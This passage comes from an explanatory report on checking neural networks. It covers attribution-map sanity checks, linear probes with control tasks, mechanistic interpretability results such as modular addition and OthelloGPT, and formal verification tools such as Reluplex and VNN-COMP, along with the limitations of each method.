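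That outline appears in the map whatever the gradient is, because the background pixels in MNIST's digit images are zero, which makes the product of gradient and input zero there too. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but some of their maps still highlighted the digit.

LRP has the same weakness to some extent. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows LRP maps in which the structure of a bird remains visible after several blocks have been randomised. The result about the horses still stands because the edited photographs confirm it independently, but a plausible LRP map with no such check is weak evidence.

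Two replies defend the methods that failed. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of images caused the failure. If a picture contains only one centred object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and a sound method would then give similar maps for both. To test this, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one set of categories. Guided BackProp highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

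Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Their team includes five of the six people who wrote the horse study. If the early layers don't respond to plain grass, no later layer can respond to it either, whether trained or random. A faithful map should therefore still give the grass no importance when only the later layers are random. They also show that the scoring favors noisy maps. A method that returned new random noise each time, without using the network at all, would get an excellent score because two random maps never resemble each other. In a different test, they blurred the parts of a photograph that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the network's output. Guided BackProp and several versions of LRP did better on this test than plain gradients.

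The argument about early layers applies only to partly random networks, but Guided BackProp's map also persisted when all the weights were random. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments answer that result better. The two researchers agree that a useful map must depend on the network, but conclude that the test is too weak to rank methods that can all pass it on suitable images. Researchers still use the test as a first check, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for a newer type of image network.

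### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Even if an attribution map depends on the network, it also has to help someone who doesn't yet know what is wrong with the network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by training networks with known faults. They added one of three marks to the training images of one category: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the mark to other images switched its answer to that category more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

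On images with the tag, they compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For networks that classify dog breeds, plain gradients scored 0.71 on the faulty network and 0.76 on the normal one, which ignored the tag. A high-contrast tag can evidently receive high attribution whether or not the network relies on it, so an engineer who saw it highlighted could easily raise a false alarm. None of the attribution methods reliably showed when a network depended on the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

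The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible faults, people who saw only the faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, and people who saw attribution maps gave it a 3. The warning did not change the median for attribution maps. Only one method led people to reject the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. That method measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so it worked only for people who had been warned.

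Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the maps contain the information even if people can't see it. For each of three marks, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple images of shapes. A separate classifier then learned to tell whether a single map came from a faulty network. On maps from networks it had not seen, it was right 83.1% of the time for a stripe, 79.9% for a small square and 71.7% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even when the image didn't contain the mark.

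But the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same fault, so somebody had to know about the fault before building the classifier. An engineer who has one network and doesn't suspect a fault has no such examples. Clustering the maps comes closer to solving this problem, and the blue padding shows that it can find a shortcut nobody suspected. However, it works only if the shortcut produces a recognisable group of maps among the images examined, and a faint blur might not.

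### Linear probes

A probe looks for a property that researchers name in advance. The previous section mentioned linear probes that read the force on a planet from a network's activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Researchers keep the network fixed, and fit w and b on examples with known answers so that p is close to 1 when the property holds and close to 0 when it doesn't. They then measure accuracy on held-out examples.

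Suppose one activation in the bracket network equals the current depth. A logistic probe that multiplies this activation by 4 and subtracts 6 can classify whether the depth is at least 2. It gives p = 0.12 at depth 1 and p = 0.88 at depth 2.

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image networks. Researchers now use them widely on language models. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) lists probes for grammar, facts, sentiment, truthfulness, refusals and whether the model's answer will be correct. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that uses the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to separate true from false statements with 94% accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign that the model has determined whether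 a statement is true by the time it reaches its early to middle layers. The accuracy alone supports only the weaker claim that a linear formula can separate the true and false statements in that dataset.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the property instead of reading it from the network. A powerful enough probe could calculate the depth from the raw string of brackets alone. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang propose measuring how much a probe can learn by itself.

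Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a language model and labels "walk" as a verb. It may have found that the model represents grammar, or it may have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses this example and sets out the control. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, relabel all the sentences accordingly and train the same kind of probe on the new labels. Then

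selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that does well on both tasks is good at memorising words, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, because the model may represent the property even if this probe can't show it.

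*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task's assumption that activations can't contain the random labels. Activations usually reveal which word the model has read, and the control task gives each word one fixed label, so a probe can work out the label from the word. In the paper, one probe was right on about 94.3% of the real parts of speech and 74.5% of the random ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

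Recent research adapts the control to the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random successful state above a random failed one. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

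### From reading to changing

A more serious limitation is that even a perfectly selective probe can detect a property that doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose the bracket network has a second activation that counts the symbols read so far, and every later weight on it is zero. A probe could recover the count without error, but changing the count would not change the network's answers.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the property. Researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different value, run the remaining layers and check whether the output changes as predicted. After the bracket network processes "((", they could change the activations to raise the probe's depth value from 2 to 3. If the network uses these activations to track depth, it should reject "))" and accept ")))". Changing the symbol count should have no effect.

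Real networks seldom keep a property in a single activation, but a linear probe suggests a direction in which to move. Subtracting a multiple of w reverses the probe's score s = w·h + b:

new h = h − 2s × w / (w·w)

The new score is s − 2s = −s, so a confident yes becomes an equally confident no. This is the smallest change to the activations that reverses the score. The output still has to change in the specific way the researchers predicted, because almost any large disturbance will change it somehow.

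### The Othello board

The best-known use of this method is on the transformers from the previous section that learned to predict Othello moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a separate probe for each square of the board to read whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with one hidden layer recovered most of the board. The one-hidden-layer probes did much worse on a network with random weights.

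They then took the network trained on synthetic games and adjusted its activations at a chosen position until the probe's output for one square changed to a disc of the opposite colour. If the network used this board to choose moves, its predictions should change to moves that are legal on the altered board, and they mostly did. This also worked for boards that no legal game can reach. The network can't have memorised moves for these positions, so the result is good evidence that it calculates moves from something like a board.

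The poor result for linear probes depended on what they were trained to predict. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the probes worked very well. Colour was harder to read because it depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t separates black from white, but a probe with a hidden layer can calculate the product. Using the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could alter the board represented in the activations by adding a single direction to them, and the predicted moves again changed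 to match.

A probe may therefore fail only because researchers have described the property differently from the way the network represents it. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network barely represented the board.

The intervention shows that the network uses the board, but not how it works out the board from the moves. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) examined individual neurons and found many that seem to follow narrow rules. For example, a neuron might respond when a certain square has just been played and particular neighbours are occupied, and adjust the network's representation of a few squares. The network appears to combine many of these rules instead of applying one general rule for flipping discs to every line. Its board can be right in nearly all ordinary games and still be wrong in positions the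 rules don't cover. Such errors are compatible with its high score on the compression test, which also used a sample of games.

### Maps and probes on other inputs

An attribution map describes one decision on one input, and clustering many maps extends the description to a dataset. A probe's accuracy, like any other test error, is measured on particular examples. A probe that correctly decodes a thousand positions from synthetic Othello games may still fail on positions from championship games. Interventions that succeed on a thousand synthetic positions may also fail on championship positions.

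*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes for truth in language models failed even on negated sentences. A probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" could do well by detecting that the two names belong together, but it would then also accept "Paris is not in France". Detecting truth and detecting related names both fit the training sentences, so the probe is underspecified in the same way as the networks it examines.

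*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar failure for probes that estimate how well a text's writer knows a foreign language. The estimates were much less reliable on collections of learners' writing that the probes hadn't been trained on. In the model Qwen3-4B, linear probes on layers after about the 25th seemed to find nothing that carried over to the new collections. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) notes that probes for safety-related behaviour such as deception also generalize unevenly, and that the cases that matter most may look unlike any examples researchers have collected.

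Maps and probes can also miss parts of a network that ordinary inputs don't activate. Suppose the earlier network, which fails only when 20 particular bits match a pattern, has one neuron that detects the pattern. On any other input this neuron outputs zero, so the LRP rule above gives it no relevance. A probe for the pattern needs examples that contain it, and random inputs rarely do. The neuron's weights can still be read even if no input activates it.

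## Can the learned algorithm be recovered from the weights?

Engineers can read all the millions of weights in a trained network and still not understand what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to translate those weights into an algorithm that people can follow. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces one behaviour, and then try to describe what each piece of the circuit calculates.

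One of the most complete results comes from a small task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on all the others.

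### Adding angles

The network adds numbers much as one adds hours on a clock. For a modulus P and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/P. The algorithm has four steps:

- Turn each input into a point on a circle, so that a becomes (cos wa, sin wa) and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb).
- Calculate the point for the angle w(a + b), using cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb.
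- Give every possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.
- Do this for several values of k and add up the scores.

With a modulus of 12 and k = 1, each number is 30° from the next. To add 9 and 7, the first step puts 9 at 270°, the point (0, −1), and 7 at 210°, the point (−0.87, −0.5). The identities then give

cos = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5

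sin = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

This is the point at 120°, where 4 lies. The answer 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The trained network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

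Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by splitting the network's weights and activations into waves. They then tested it by removing or replacing parts of the network:

- They replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with formulas that each use a single value of k. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy didn't change.
- They removed waves from the output scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other wave did no harm.
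- They removed all the waves except those the algorithm uses, and the loss fell by 70%.
- They removed from the middle layer's activations the ten directions that carry the five waves. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The third result is especially strong evidence, because removing everything the explanation left out should have made the network worse if any of it had been useful.

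### Progress before the test loss fell

The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Between these two points, the test loss could suggest that the network was learning nothing useful.

Nanda and colleagues used the recovered algorithm to re-examine earlier stages of training. They measured a restricted loss, keeping only the five waves in the output scores, and an excluded loss on the training pairs, using the output scores without those waves. Removing the waves should do little harm to a network that answers from memory.

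| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network first memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 epochs it relied increasingly on the five waves, while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss accurately reflected the network's continued errors on new pairs, but it did not reveal the change in how the network answered the training pairs. Another measure, the concentration of the weights in a few waves, rose sharply only when the test loss fell.

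Nanda and colleagues attribute the final change to weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero throughout training. The wave algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so once it works, weight decay favours removing the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks didn't grok. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together.

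These measures depend on knowing which five waves the finished network uses, so in this form they can't give a warning during a first training run. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the test loss would fall, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks solve the same kind of problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They call the algorithm above the Clock. Some of their networks instead used a method they call the Pizza, which starts with the same points on a circle but averages them.

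On the circle of 12, the numbers 9 and 7 lie at 270° and 210°, so their midpoint is in the direction of 240°. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, 60°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on this line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

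The two methods give these scores to an answer c:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. It is 0.87 for 9 and 7 but zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The pair 5 and 11 and the pair 1 and 7 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles with different values of k. It got only 32.8% of sums right when the team kept just one circle, and 100% with six.

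Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart. One compares how the output responds to a small change in each of the two input points. A Pizza network adds the points first, so it should respond the same way to a change in either, whereas a Clock network multiplies parts of one point by parts of the other. The similarity between the responses was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.

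The other measure is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network, whose scores depend heavily on the difference, and 0.85 for the Clock network.

Both networks had 100% validation accuracy, and anyone could check all 3,481 pairs. Judged by behaviour, both had learned addition modulo 59. If the designers had asked for a particular mechanism, such as adding the angles, only the Clock network would qualify. No test of the final answers alone could have distinguished the two, but someone with access to the scores behind those answers could detect the difference with the second measure, without reading the weights.

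Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. When the team gradually reduced the influence of attention, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the Clock to the Pizza, and wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers met the team's strict test for circular inputs. The team left a detailed analysis of the others for later research.

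### Partial rules for arithmetic

Large language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four such models, including Llama3-8B, on questions such as "226 − 68 =". To locate the circuit, meaning the components that carry out the arithmetic, the researchers replaced one component's activations at a time with those from a different question and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

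The important calculations took place in the middle and late layers, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for good performance. Many of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern. For example, one was highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range.

It takes several rules of this kind to find the answer. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour answers from 150 to 180, another answers that end in 8, and a third answers from 140 to 165. Together they favour 158, the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of rule.

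They then tested whether the rules affect the answers. Switching off all the neurons of one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions where the rule applied, and by less on other questions. The remaining rules could often still produce the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the rules that applied to a question brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined. On average, more rules applied to the sums the models got wrong than to those they got right, but the rules gave slightly less support to the right answer, so a lack of relevant rules was usually not the cause of the errors.

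Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the language models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table. The line between an algorithm and a collection of rules is less sharp than this suggests. Each wave in the modular addition network also only partly narrows down the answer, and the network gets the right answer by adding the waves together. But the five waves combine into one formula that covers every pair of inputs, while the language models' rules have gaps, since some neurons don't respond to every question that matches their pattern.

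The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves, and acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the models. Their results apply to models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time could more easily learn the column method taught in school.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that internal disorder may be common even in networks whose outputs are exactly right. They used networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its behaviour on its whole input domain. Each neuron's activations can also be drawn as a picture.

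One study compared two networks that produce the same image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a search in which networks evolve without a fixed target. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished image. The evolved network's neurons mostly represented meaningful parts of the picture, and changing its weights varied features of the image in an orderly way.

The trained network had what the team calls a fractured entangled representation. The network handles a single idea, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces (fractured), and changing one feature also disturbs others that should be independent (entangled). The team suggests that large models may have the same problem, which would make it harder for them to generalise where training examples are scarce, or to learn new things. For instance, if a model has separate mechanisms for arithmetic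 in physics and in calculus, improving one won't help the other.

The evidence for large models is weak. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that drawing single images is a toy problem, and expect some readers to doubt that the disorder matters. Their two networks also differ in several ways. Evolution changed the connections as well as the weights, had no fixed target, and reached the skull by way of earlier images, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. Gradient descent towards a single target also doesn't always produce disorder, since Nanda and colleagues' network learned a compact algorithm that covered every pair. The collections of arithmetic rules, however, look much more like the fractured knowledge that Kumar and colleagues describe.

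### How to check an explanation

Researchers can mistake a plausible explanation for the network's real algorithm, so they need ways to test explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, proposes five criteria. The importance an explanation gives to each component should match the effect of changing that component. The explanation should account for most of the behaviour, and it should stay the same when irrelevant details such as the random seed change. The components it names should cause the behaviour. It should also help readers better predict what the network will do.

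For the causal criterion, researchers remove a circuit by replacing its activations with some reference value, such as their average. Two of the survey's scores are then

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / full performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / full performance

If accuracy falls from 90% to 9% without the circuit, its necessity is 0.9. A low score doesn't prove that a component is unused, because other components may compensate for its removal, as the arithmetic rules did. The survey therefore recommends comparing each score with the effect of removing randomly chosen components of the same size, and checking that the removal doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

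When an explanation supplies a replacement for part of the network, researchers can measure how much performance the replacement recovers:

share recovered = (loss with part removed − loss with replacement) / (loss with part removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, removing the part raises it to 8.0, and the replacement brings it back to 2.6. The replacement has recovered 5.4/6, or 90%, of the lost performance. If the researchers remove the part more gently and the loss rises only to 4.0, the same replacement recovers just 70%. The percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers removed the part.

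The measure that Nikankin and colleagues used for their circuit also needs careful interpretation. They kept the circuit, replaced everything else with averages, and divided the score of the right answer by the highest score of any answer. After rescaling, the circuit reached 0.96 of the full model's value. This isn't the same as 96% accuracy, because a circuit could give the right answer almost the highest score every time and still rank another answer first. They also tested the circuit on just 100 questions per operation, all of which the model had answered correctly, while there are about half a million additions with a total of at most 1,000.

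### Several explanations that pass

Different explanations of the same network can also pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network calculates "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to calculate it is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

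The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team tried every circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right answers without the rest of the network. Each circuit's activations were consistent with an average of about 536 different assignments of logical operations to its neurons.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for each one's intermediate results in the network. They tested each possible match by swapping activations between inputs. For example, if a neuron is thought to represent "both inputs are true", the team records its value when both are true and inserts it into a run where only one is. If the explanation is right, the network's answer should change from true to false. For both algorithms, the team found places in the network that passed every swap, with a combined total of 159 places.

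As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement, since two explanations count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But two different algorithms also passed, so some of the disagreement is real. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so many explanations fit it, much as many functions fit a small test set. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, though it levelled off after four operations. The wave algorithm has to match 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, so it probably has far fewer plausible alternatives.

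The same problem has come up in ordinary research. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that studied the same model on an algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations. They suggest choosing between rival explanations partly by simplicity and by how well each predicts new observations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone is enough to choose, because the best candidates may differ by a single neuron. They also consider the practical option of accepting several explanations if each lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses.

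### Circuits in large language models

Researchers have explained some simple behaviours of language models. If a text contains the tokens "B C" and later "B" again, a model will often predict "C" next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how a small transformer with two attention layers does this. One component copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "C" also holds information about "B". At the second "B", another component, called an induction head, uses that information to locate "C" and raise its score. Larger models use the same principle with a more complicated mechanism.

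For other behaviours, researchers often study a simplified copy of the model. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the layers between the attention layers with a more interpretable component trained to give similar outputs. The researchers then trace the steps from a prompt to the model's answer through this replacement model and draw them as an attribution graph. They validated the method on simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model. Anthropic (2025) later released tools for drawing such graphs for models with public weights, and says the graphs only partially reveal the steps a model took.

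The developers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rough figure is based on their own judgement, and their published examples come from the successes. Even a successful graph covers a single prompt and describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. The method doesn't replace the attention layers.

Researchers can also test a circuit on only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A circuit built from ordinary prompts would omit a neuron that responds only to a rare 20-bit pattern, like the one described earlier, yet could still score perfectly on necessity and sufficiency. Nanda and colleagues could rule out such an omission by running their network on all 12,769 pairs. For a domain too large to test in full, researchers would have to prove that the parts outside the circuit never change the answer.

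## Can a proof cover every input?

However many inputs engineers sample, they can miss one on which the network fails. A proof can cover a whole set of inputs at once because it deals with ranges of values instead of individual inputs. In formal verification, an engineer supplies a trained network, a set of inputs and a specification, which states precisely what the network must do on that set. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof that the specification holds for every input in the set, or for a counterexample. It may run out of time before finding either.

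### Bounds and cases

Consider a tiny network with one input x and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a common activation function that returns its input if positive (the unit is then active) and 0 otherwise. Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the specification requires that y never exceed 1.5. There are infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover them all.

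Interval arithmetic passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

- x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
- ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) therefore each lie between 0 and 1.
- Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the specification. It isn't a counterexample either, because y would reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic produces this loose bound because it bounds the two units separately.

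Splitting the input range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is zero or more, the second unit returns 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first unit returns 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1 and the specification holds. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.9, the verifier could have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

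A unit is undecided if the range of its input includes both positive and negative numbers. The verifier may have to consider each undecided unit both as active and as inactive, so each one can double the number of cases. Ten undecided units can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The small network has two undecided units but needed only two cases instead of four, because deciding one unit also decided the other. Practical verifiers rely on this happening often.

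### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is enough to check it, but no known algorithm can always find a counterexample, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the network's size.

Such a proof can be hard to find because ReLU networks can compute logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when at least one of them is. A network built from such pieces can check whether a set of true-or-false values satisfies a logical formula. Proving that its output never reaches 1 amounts to proving that the formula has no solution, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this quickly for every formula.

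Earlier specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities:

- Give each unit two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and write the rest of the network as linear equations.
- Add the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the specification, so that any solution is a counterexample.
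- Start with values that may break some of these constraints and repair them one at a time.
- If the same unit has needed five repairs, split the problem into an active and an inactive case.
- Keep tightening the range of each variable, since this may decide other units without a split.

If every case leads to a contradiction, the specification holds. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, the tighter ranges were enough to determine which case applied to each remaining unit.

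They applied Reluplex to ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that total less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

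Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even a clean run of that length would only bound the failure rate at two in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues instead tried to prove ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead | 42 | Holds for all | 7.8 hours |
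| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| Score for "clear" stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
| "Clear" is never the worst option if the intruder is distant and much slower | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |

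The last property was a bad specification. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous instruction, so after an earlier turn they may score "clear" badly even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. The counterexamples exposed the mistake in this specification, but if a specification is too weak, the verifier proves it and nothing alerts the engineers to the bad behaviour it allows.

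### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 24, with 3,373 problems in total. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost.

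The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines case splitting with bounds that are linear functions of the input. For the small network above, these bounds are

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

for any x between −1 and 1. When the verifier adds them, x cancels out and the upper bound on y is exactly 1, without any splitting. Linear bounds keep some of the connection between units that interval arithmetic loses.

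The table gives the winner's results on six benchmarks:

| What the verifier must prove | Parameters per network | Time per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the aircraft networks | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| A controller's safety certificate is valid in every state within set limits | 1,000 to 4,000 | About 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its class | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
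| Small pixel changes don't change the class (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| The same, for small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| The same, for a large image network (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft problems show how much verifiers have improved, since Reluplex took days to solve some of them and couldn't solve others. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves few units undecided. Transformers also use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Even VGG-16 is small compared with the language model Llama3-8B, which has about 60 times as many parameters.

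These shares don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary images, because images that a simple method could verify were removed from the CIFAR-100 problems to make the benchmark harder. In a broader test, α,β-CROWN ran on 60,000 problems for six networks trained to make such proofs possible, and only 5% were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier's proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Reluplex, for example, uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be much slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the rounding prevents them from fully guaranteeing its results.

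In the competition, the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network. They have no comparable check on a claim that a specification holds, unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. The winner had one and a tool called NeuralSAT had 94. (Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote its counterexamples.)

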